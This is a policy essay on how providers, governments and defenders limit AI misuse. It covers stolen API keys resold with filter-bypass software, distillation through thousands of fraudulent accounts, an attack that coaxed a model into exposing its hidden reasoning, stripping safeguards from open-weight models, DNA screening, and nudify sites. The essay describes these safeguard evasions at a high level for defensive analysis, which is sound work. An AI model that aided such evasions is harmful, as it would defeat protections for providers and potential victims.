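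There is some evidence that restricting the strongest models kept them out of criminals' hands. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Only vetted organizations could use Mythos, so this is what we would expect if the restrictions worked. The evidence is weaker for Fable, which was announced less than three months before the end of the period the report covered, so criminals may not have had much time to try it. In both cases, Anthropic could report only the misuse it found.

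### Storm-2139 and the stolen keys

Identity checks don't stop someone who steals a verified customer's access. Programs usually identify themselves to an API with a *key*, a long string of characters that works like a password. People leave keys in published code or lose them to malware, and whoever gets one can send requests at the owner's expense. The provider checked the owner's identity accurately, but someone else is now using the access. Banks have the same problem when a real person opens an account and later lends it to a scammer.

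Microsoft's Azure service rents OpenAI's models to businesses. In 2024, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected Azure customers' API keys and resold access, along with software that helped buyers get past the content filters. Buyers used the models to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft canceled the keys and added safeguards, but new stolen keys were easy to find. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia.

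The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, which disrupted the service and helped Microsoft gather evidence. Members of the group began guessing online which of them were being sued, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. In February 2025 Microsoft named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

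The lawsuit hurt Storm-2139 in much the same way as the police operation hurt LockBit. The group could replace a canceled key, but losing its website and anonymity in the lawsuit threatened its whole business. Microsoft could not have brought the case without the API's records of how the stolen keys were used. It did not publish figures on how much resale continued elsewhere.

The new access programs make stolen keys less useful. Anthropic's Defense tier accepts only keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026, it will accept no keys at all. The two higher tiers already accept none on Anthropic's own platform. Instead of using a key, a program has to prove its identity each time it requests a short-lived pass.

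### Twenty-four thousand accounts

The hardest test of account controls has come from rival AI companies using *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit customers from using their answers to build competitors. The harm from distillation is mainly commercial, but it also matters for misuse, because a copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and its owner may let anyone download it. Distillers also have more money and patience than most criminals, so their attempts show what account controls can withstand.

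In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other firms.

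Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, which is about as strict as a customer check can get, but the companies got around this by buying access from resellers. The resellers ran what Anthropic calls hydra clusters, large networks of accounts spread across its API and several cloud platforms. One network had more than 20,000 accounts open at once and mixed the companies' distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it.

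On average each account handled about 700 exchanges, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach, so a limit on each account would have missed the campaigns. Individual requests also looked innocent. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The company noticed the campaigns because near-identical prompts arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, some of which shared payment details and worked in step.

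Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The new model gave MiniMax better material, and nothing in MiniMax's accounts or software seems to have slowed the switch.

The condition for when an offender stops explains why closing accounts did so little. Suppose that replacing an account costs $25, for a subscription and a rented phone number. Replacing all 24,000 would cost $600,000, or less than 4 cents for each of the 16 million exchanges. As with the spammer's web domains, the replacement cost R is so low that even frequent closures add little to the daily cost. The expected punishment, pF, is close to zero because an American company has little hope of enforcing its terms of service against a firm in China. The remaining term is b, the value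 of what the distiller takes away.

### Making the answers worth less

In September the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory. They named the three companies that Anthropic had accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. When a provider blocked one route, such as an API, a cloud company or a reseller, the distillers' software automatically switched to another. The companies also tested the quality of the answers to find out whether a provider had taken countermeasures, much as pharmacy sellers learned to recognize the researchers' orders.

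The agencies advised providers to look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to share what they find with one another. They also recommended giving suspected distillers subtly different answers. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), these answers can have shallower reasoning or a different style, and the provider would not tell the account holder. Distillers whose accounts are closed know to open new ones, but they may not notice worse answers and may train on them. SecureWorld points out that honest heavy users can now wonder whether their own answers have been altered too.

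A campaign against OpenAI in July shows how quickly the number of accounts in an attack can grow. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25 it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, which is far too few to trip a rate limit. By July 28, when OpenAI stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

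The July attackers wanted the model's reasoning, which OpenAI normally hides, showing only a summary. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, they manipulated the model into reproducing the reasoning in a form they could read, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. OpenAI fixed the bug, banned the accounts and tightened its sign-up checks. It blamed people working for Moonshot AI for a core part of the campaign but published no evidence for this.

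Both companies later reported large improvements in keeping the reasoning hidden. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's figure for harvested reasoning text, which is 10 to 100 times lower than before. Anthropic can measure only the harvesting it recognizes, so both figures would miss a distiller that has learned to look like an ordinary customer.

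OpenAI's figures come from tests instead of real traffic. Extraction attempts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). If each attempt is independent, an attacker would need about two tries per success against the first model and 500 against the second. GPT-6 Astra failed more than half of these tests even though OpenAI had fixed the July bug before releasing it. The attackers in the tests were AI models that OpenAI ran itself, and real attackers may use methods that those models did not try.

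These cuts make closing accounts more worthwhile. If each account yields a tenth as much, a distiller needs ten times as many for the same amount. At the hypothetical $25 each, the 24,000 accounts become 240,000 and cost $6 million, a little more than DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million for its final training run. If each yields a hundredth, the distiller needs 2.4 million accounts and $60 million. Spammers could respond to better filters by sending more messages at almost no cost, but a distiller has to pay for each account, and each one it adds risks exposing the whole network. OpenAI now closes entire networks, thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

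The calculation assumes that the distiller needs the hidden reasoning. OpenAI tested this by training copies of one small model on different material. According to 新智元, the copies trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests than those trained on the summaries and final answers that customers can see. Summaries and answers still teach a model something, though, and no provider can hide those from its customers.

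Sources disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese companies. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the number of exchanges a crude measure and notes that training on another model's answers sometimes makes the student worse. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Both views could be right if the data is valuable but hard to use. In that case, a well-staffed laboratory would gain more from stolen answers than a criminal gang would.

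The committee also recommended penalizing companies that extract capabilities illicitly, which would raise pF. When the White House threatened action in April, Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten China's AI laboratories. Naming a company in an advisory does it little harm if its customers are mostly in other countries or care more about price than about the advisory.

Providers are also trying to raise R. Around November 2, OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). A few days later, many users reported sudden bans, including some who said they had broken no rules. Shared cards had helped identify DeepSeek's accounts. A new payment card is harder to get than a new email address, though gray-market resellers can presumably get cards in bulk, as rogue payment companies did with shell companies and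 bank accounts.

OpenAI's new usage policy, in force since November 20, requires companies that pass on access to its models to get its approval. Gray-market resellers are unlikely to apply. But they get much of their access through cloud companies and legitimate resellers, which could lose their contracts with OpenAI.

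## What can infrastructure do once a model can be downloaded?

AI companies can filter requests, close accounts and withdraw a model only because every request passes through computers they control. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, so its developer never sees the requests. Controls on the best closed models hold offenders back until an open-weight model catches up, which has recently taken two to seven months, depending on the test. Defenders can use that time for measures that work whichever model an attacker uses. Gene synthesis companies can refuse to make dangerous DNA, and software makers can fix the flaws that attackers would exploit. So far, DNA screening has large gaps, and people are fixing software flaws far more slowly than AI is finding them.

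### What a developer gives up

A downloaded model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests. But people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The developer can't recall downloaded copies or correct mistakes in them.

A developer can still wait before releasing the weights. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested its safeguards. It had trained the model specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first. The delay could give defenders only a short head start, because Z.ai's control ended when it published the weights.

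Cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers can filter requests too, but a customer can rent a bare server elsewhere and install the model there. The host would then know little more than who paid. If the model fits on a home computer, there is no host to know even that. According to a 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

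Openness also has benefits. A hospital can run such a model without sending patient data to anyone, and no provider can change or discontinue it. It is also often cheaper. A long simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and would have cost an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Both attackers and security staff testing their own networks benefit from these savings.

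### How far behind are the open models?

The most recent measurement is Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). It takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4. By this measure, the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

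Most measurements of hacking ability show a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI, while AISI used its own tests and simulated networks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, matched GLM-5.2 to earlier closed models.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
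| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months (2 at release) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a hacking lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed. But the measured lag depends a lot on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, which would inflate their models' scores.

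Raschka's method also leaves out models that closed companies have not released to the public, and those give defenders the longest head start. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that GLM-5.3 arrived within five months of Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview, with a similar ability to build complete attacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, though CAISI also studied the model's hacking skills and rated them the best of any open-weight model.

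### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this lag an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period when people know what offenders will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. She distinguishes between controlling the frontier, the strongest models at any time, and controlling a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid. Matching a given capability takes less computing power every year, so a government that tried to contain one forever would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success.

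Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay the spread of a capability, as they already do by keeping their newest models closed, and researchers can forecast it earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had similarly argued for adaptation to complement limits on the models.

Delaying open-weight models can shorten the time the public is exposed before a defense is ready. Suppose a defense takes 18 months to build and open-weight models catch up after six, leaving the public exposed for 12 months. Delaying the models by three months would cut the exposure to nine months, and so would finishing the defense three months sooner. If nobody can build a defense, a delay only postpones the harm, though it still spares the people who would have been hurt in the meantime.

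### Should defenses be where the harm happens?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, go further than Toner. They set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology* and defended it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They favor resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent. A government trying to keep capable models from spreading would have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, and a single advance that made training cheaper could undo the effort.

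Attackers also need more than a model. Someone who wants to cause an epidemic needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skills, and defenders can act at each of those steps. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that people dealt with internet worms without restricting computers, through better operating systems, rewards for reporting flaws, faster patching and defences such as the Windows firewall. They admit that the transition was painful and that teenagers briefly took down some of the largest websites.

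Kapoor and Narayanan object to restricting AI companies partly because this burdens firms that are not directly responsible for the harm. But so does every gatekeeper duty, including one they support, a requirement that gene synthesis companies screen orders. A better argument for screening is that it affects fewer lawful users, which makes it better targeted in the terms of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Few customers order genes that resemble those of a dangerous virus, whereas a restriction on a general model affects everyone who uses it.

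The most serious reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that some harms have no good downstream defense, or none that can be built within the lag. Anderljung and Hazell made this argument about toxic chemicals. Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short and the necessary changes too hard, and that AI-aided attacks could then do huge damage. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports another critic's point that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can.

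Kapoor and Narayanan grant part of this. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and think restricting access may help in the short run. They also say the US government is bad at the patient, cooperative policymaking that resilience requires. That weakens their case, because a defense that depends on a slow government may come years after the open-weight model is released. How well their approach works therefore depends on how far along particular defenses are.

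### Screening orders for DNA

A laboratory that needs a gene usually sends its sequence, the string of letters that spells out the gene, to a company that makes the DNA and ships it. Before shipping, software compares the sequence, and the protein it would produce, with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If there is a close match, a specialist decides whether it matters, since dangerous organisms share many harmless genes with their ordinary relatives. The company also checks who the customer is and, for a sensitive order, whether they have a legitimate reason for it. It can then refuse the order or report it to the authorities.

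Gene synthesis is a choke point because a person with a design on a computer still needs someone to make the DNA. Companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, voluntarily screen orders. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. A customer they refuse can try one of the remaining companies, which may not screen. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA. This bypasses the companies' screening, so the DNA is checked only if the machine does it.

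The US government has mostly relied on funding conditions. A White House framework of April 2024 told researchers with federal money to buy only from synthesis companies that screen, but it did not bind privately funded buyers. In May 2025, days after the requirement was due to begin, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the office missed the deadline. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 backed the same kind of funding condition, but with real enforcement. It also called for synthesis companies to share information that would help them spot malicious customers, which would make it harder for such customers to go from one company to the next.

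In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader approach, the Biotech Act, which would put legal duties on sellers regardless of who funds the buyer. The proposal will not bind sellers until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. A duty on every seller would close more of the gap than a condition on grants, just as the immobilizer directive reached Dutch drivers who would never have paid for the device.

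Screening software also has to keep up with AI. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the screening programs did not reliably recognize. Before publishing, the team worked with the programs' developers to repair them. The repaired programs caught, on average, about 97 percent of the versions most likely to still work. The team did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. Anyone who wants the team's most sensitive data has to apply for it.

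The repair took far less effort than controlling every protein design tool would have, and it protected every company that used the updated programs. It does not help with orders placed at companies that do not screen. If a fifth of the world's capacity is outside the consortium, poor coverage is probably a bigger problem than the 3 percent that the repaired programs miss. Customer checks provide a second barrier against what the programs miss, though criminals can fake identity documents cheaply.

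### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Software defenders have tried to use the buffer more directly, by having vetted organizations use strong hacking models to find and fix flaws before others have similar tools. Anthropic also uses its models to scan open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain, and publishes a running count of the results (Anthropic, 2026). The table shows the count on November 2, 2026. Its figures for review and confirmation come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

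| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Disclosed to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

About 12 percent of the disclosed flaws had a known fix. The share was 6 percent on May 22, when Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, recorded 1,596 disclosures and 97 fixes. Between the two counts, maintainers fixed about three flaws a day, while Anthropic disclosed about 21. At that rate of fixing, the 4,458 unfixed flaws would take nearly four years to clear, even with no new reports. The open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview in about five months.

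The count of fixes is probably too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, noting that Anthropic's detailed public ledger marks only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 more than in early September. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, found only two flaws credited to Anthropic that attackers had exploited. The flaws may not have been very useful to attackers, or attackers may not have found them yet. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic had released too little detail for others to check its figures.

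Anthropic and its critics both describe a shortage of people. In May Anthropic said the bottleneck was checking, reporting and patching flaws, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. In October, its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) again blamed a lack of people to check findings. The service sends unreviewed findings to projects that sign up, leaving the checking to their maintainers. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as low-severity flaws, with nine still undecided.

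Organizations with paid staff and control over their own code have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers used one of its tools to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those customers were fixing their own software, while fixes to open-source software usually depend on volunteers. In the card payment system, Visa could press banks to act because they had revenue to lose, but volunteers have no such revenue, and threatening them would not give them more time.

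Money and automation may help more. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, part of it for methods that protect against whole classes of attack, as memory-safe code does. Anthropic also began offering the model through security products that return only a result, such as a suggested patch, so customers can't ask it to write an attack. More defenders can then benefit without the vetting that direct access requires.

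Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time software makers have before Anthropic publishes a flaw. The period falls from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws reported on or after January 1, 2027. The 90-day period was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon, but Anthropic says different models increasingly find the same ones. VulnCheck's figures are consistent with this, with two findings marked as duplicates in the ledger in September and 1,670 in November, though some of that jump may reflect a change in record keeping. A shorter deadline gives attackers less time to find a flaw on their own, but publishing an unfixed flaw reveals it to them.

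### The gap between a fix and an update

A security fix protects users only after they install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested what attackers could do before then. Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code, including security fixes that have not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to build attacks that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. It succeeded against all six Firefox releases between September 17 and October 26, 2026, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each.

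The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser after about $100,000 in spending, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news report on the experiment. The Firefox attacks all relied on a previously unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27 after the researchers reported it. The researchers warn that stronger models may succeed against Chrome, and advise software makers to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

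### What each control costs an attacker

The Firefox and Chrome figures can be put into the earlier condition, that an offender continues only while b > c + R/T + pF. Suppose a gang earns $500 a day by stealing logins through a browser flaw and must build a new attack every week because each browser update breaks the last one. The table leaves out the gang's other costs and its risk of punishment.

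| Situation | Cost per day | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model, $1,000 per attack | $143 | $357 |
| Hosted model, same cost, a $25 account lost every day | $168 | $332 |
| Downloaded model, $100,000 per attack | $14,286 | −$13,786 |

A good filter on the hosted model would do more than closing accounts, because it could block the model's help entirely. But the gang can switch to a downloaded model as soon as one is good enough, which returns it to the first row. One person can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model once and share the result. After that, the replacement cost R is close to zero for every other offender, since nobody can take the copy away.

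Making the browser harder to attack raises c for every gang, whichever model it uses. One team spent the $100,000 without success, so the real price of a Chrome attack is unknown. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes the industry's traditional aim as making attacks so expensive that only those with practically unlimited budgets can afford them. Achieving that would stop most criminals, but not a government that wants a particular target badly enough.

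Installing fixes also reduces b, the gang's income, because fewer visitors are vulnerable. If income falls in proportion, the gang that pays $143 a day and earns $500 would stop making money once about 71 percent of its potential victims had the fix. A gang with the same costs that could earn $5,000 a day would keep going until about 97 percent were protected, which is much harder to achieve because the last few percent include neglected computers and devices that no longer get updates.

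## What has worked against AI-made sexual images?

Nudify services use AI to turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude image or a pornographic video. Most victims are women and girls. *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, by Lakatos and Mantzarlis, cites a Save the Children survey in which one in five young people in Spain said that someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude while they were minors.

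Governments and companies have tried conduct rules, gatekeeper duties and infrastructure controls against AI-made sexual images. The clearest measured drop came after xAI changed the AI tool itself, stopping its chatbot Grok from undressing people in images on the social network X. A new US law lets victims get images removed, and a harasser has gone to prison under it, but there is no sign yet that it has reduced the number of images. Nudify sites have mostly got around restrictions on their advertising, apps and payments.

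### What a nudify site depends on

Lakatos and Mantzarlis examined 85 nudify sites in July 2025 for Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Amazon and Cloudflare hosted or delivered 62 of them, and visitors to 53 could log in with a Google account. Some took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram. Indicator estimated that the whole trade might be worth up to $36 million a year.

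A newer survey, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), covers 181 sites with a combined 40 million unique visitors a month. Cloudflare served 104 of the sites, and the registrar Namecheap had registered 65 of the domains. The survey includes face-swapping and general image-editing sites that lacked safeguards, so its totals do not show how much the trade has grown. *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (Mantzarlis, 2025) is a better guide to growth. It reports that ten leading nudify sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier.

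Cloudflare has a large share, but sites it drops could switch to other companies that sell the same service. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue warns that the sites' standard software lets operators move quickly to another provider. Many operators also run several sites. Among 28 sites the institute examined closely, it found at least 12 groups of domains with a common operator. The sites typically build on image models that anyone can download, so no AI company can withdraw the model.

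If the 85 sites in Indicator's survey shared $36 million a year equally, each would take in about $1,160 a day. If moving to a new domain and host cost an operator $500, moving every month would cost about $17 a day, too little to close the business.

### Advertisements and app stores

Meta promised in June 2025 to crack down on ads for nudify services. It also sued a company behind a network of them, according to Indicator's *Exposing nudifier and undress apps*. But Mantzarlis found at least 9,156 ads for 11 of these tools on Facebook and Instagram between September 10 and early December, and more than 25,000 over the year. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) counted at least 4,431 more after December 4.

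The advertisers had changed their methods. Patane's *(Don't) Look at This Photograph* describes four networks of Facebook pages that ran these advertisements between August 2025 and March 2026. The ads avoided words like "undress", promised "spicy" or "naughty" videos, and linked to harmless-looking domains, some of which contained code to hide the real site from automated checks.

Better enforcement by Meta would probably have a limited effect on traffic. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue traced 161 million visits to the ten busiest sites between December 2025 and February 2026. Display advertising accounted for 2.7 percent of visits and social media for 3.6 percent, while search engines accounted for 25 percent and people going straight to the site for 52.5 percent. Some direct visitors may have first heard of the site through an advertisement, so these shares may understate the effect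 of advertising.

App stores have more control over what they offer. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photos. People had downloaded them 705 million times. The stores deleted most of these apps. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found nudify apps in both stores in March, but the same searches found none in June.

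That removed apps that openly advertised what they did. In July San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). In October Apple explicitly banned apps that hide nudify features inside ordinary photo editors, much as illegal pharmacies disguised their card payments as groceries. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman 2026) cites a Wired investigation, published soon after the ban, that found a network of more than 400 apps that people could use to make deepfakes.

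Sherman, who campaigns for the stores to face legal action, also cites a finding that Apple and Google made $3.9 billion from nudify apps. That figure includes Grok, which people also use for much else, so it is a poor measure of the income from fake nudes.

### Card payments and Civitai

Losing card payments ruined most sellers of pirated software in 2011, partly because few customers would pay any other way. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue has since found nudify sites that get around this problem. A customer clicks "pay by card" and sees a familiar Visa checkout, but an intermediary turns the payment into cryptocurrency for the site. The customer never has to handle cryptocurrency, and card companies have trouble identifying the seller.

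One site with more than a million visitors a month also recruited "dealers" to take payments through their personal Venmo, Cash App and Revolut accounts, and advertised that they could earn $1,000 to $5,000 a month. Other sites accept Telegram Stars, a currency that people buy through Apple's or Google's payment system. Apple and Google prohibit nudify apps, but they process some of the payments for nudify bots on Telegram.

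Civitai, a site where people share image models, also lost its card payments. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, mention that it turned to cryptocurrency in 2025 after mainstream payment companies withdrew, and that it changed its policies as legal scrutiny increased. They give no figures for the site's income or traffic, so the effect on its business is unclear.

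Users can customize an image model to reproduce a particular person from a handful of photos. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, researchers have found nearly 35,000 such models available for download since late 2022, most of them on model-sharing sites. Payment companies can press a site like Civitai to stop offering these models, but they cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

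### Suing the operators

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024. The number of sites had grown to 22 by February 2026 (Mantzarlis 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). A settlement shut down two sites, porngen.art and undresser.ai (*Nudify app's plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show*). Clothoff, another site Chiu was trying to close, had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average earlier that year.

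Prosecutors have also seized domains. The US Justice Department took over several sites that published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot 2026, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*). In September 2026 Manhattan's district attorney took down 12 sites with videos of more than 1,200 people, but would not say whether anyone would face charges (Greig 2026, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*). A seizure can remove a large collection at once, but an operator who remains free and kept a copy can put it back online at another address, as many booters did after police seized their domains.

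### Did the Take It Down Act deter anyone?

The Take It Down Act became law on May 19, 2025. Under the Act, knowingly publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, is a federal crime (Dupree, Hanlon and Laub, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now in Full Effect*, 2026). The crime is publishing the image, so a student who makes a fake nude of a classmate and shows it to nobody has not committed it.

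British law goes further. Since February 6, 2026, it has been a crime to create such an image of an adult or ask someone else to make one. An act passed that April also criminalizes supplying nudification tools.

The first person convicted under the American law was James Strahler, 37, of Columbus, Ohio. The Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes* says he had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based AI models on his phone. He harassed his victims with threats of violence and with real and AI-made sexual images. He also uploaded fake images of one woman and her mother to an adult website, according to Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole*.

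404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that Strahler received 15 years in prison. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so the case does not show what sentence someone would get for publishing a deepfake alone. But it does show where punishment can work well, because a man who harasses women he knows is much easier to find than the owner of a nudify site. Closing one site would hardly have stopped Strahler, who had 100 AI models on his phone.

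The House of Representatives passed the Act on April 28, 2025, which made it almost certain to become law. A week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for deepfake pornography, closed after a service provider dropped it. To look for a wider effect, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compared deepfake activity on three other sites with a forecast of what would have happened without these two events. They built each site's forecast from its other categories of pornography, weighted so that the mix matched the deepfake section's earlier activity. They repeated the calculation for the other categories to see how unusual the change in the deepfake section was.

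| Section | Average weekly difference from the forecast | Rank among the categories tested |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, requests | +3,294 posts | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 posts | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | +111 new contributors | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 posts | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +11 new contributors | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 posts | 23rd of 43 |
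| Website B, celebrities | −65 posts | 8th of 48 |

Activity rose in most of these sections. Displacement from other sites probably explains only a small part of the increase, although Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved activity between sites. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while the extra posts on Website A and in the AI-generated section of Website B came to about 840 a week. AI image tools were also improving and spreading that year, which would have increased activity in deepfake sections relative to other pornography even without the Act. Activity on Website A began to climb in March, before the House vote.

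The study therefore gives good evidence that passing the law did not suppress deepfakes, and weaker evidence that it caused the increase. The study ends in September 2025, before platforms had to remove images on request, so it cannot show the effect of enforcement since then.

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on the 4chan board, 86 percent asked for fake sexual images, mostly of private individuals. Posters often described these people as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. The posters could in principle be prosecuted, as Strahler was, but 4chan is anonymous and many victims may never see the request.

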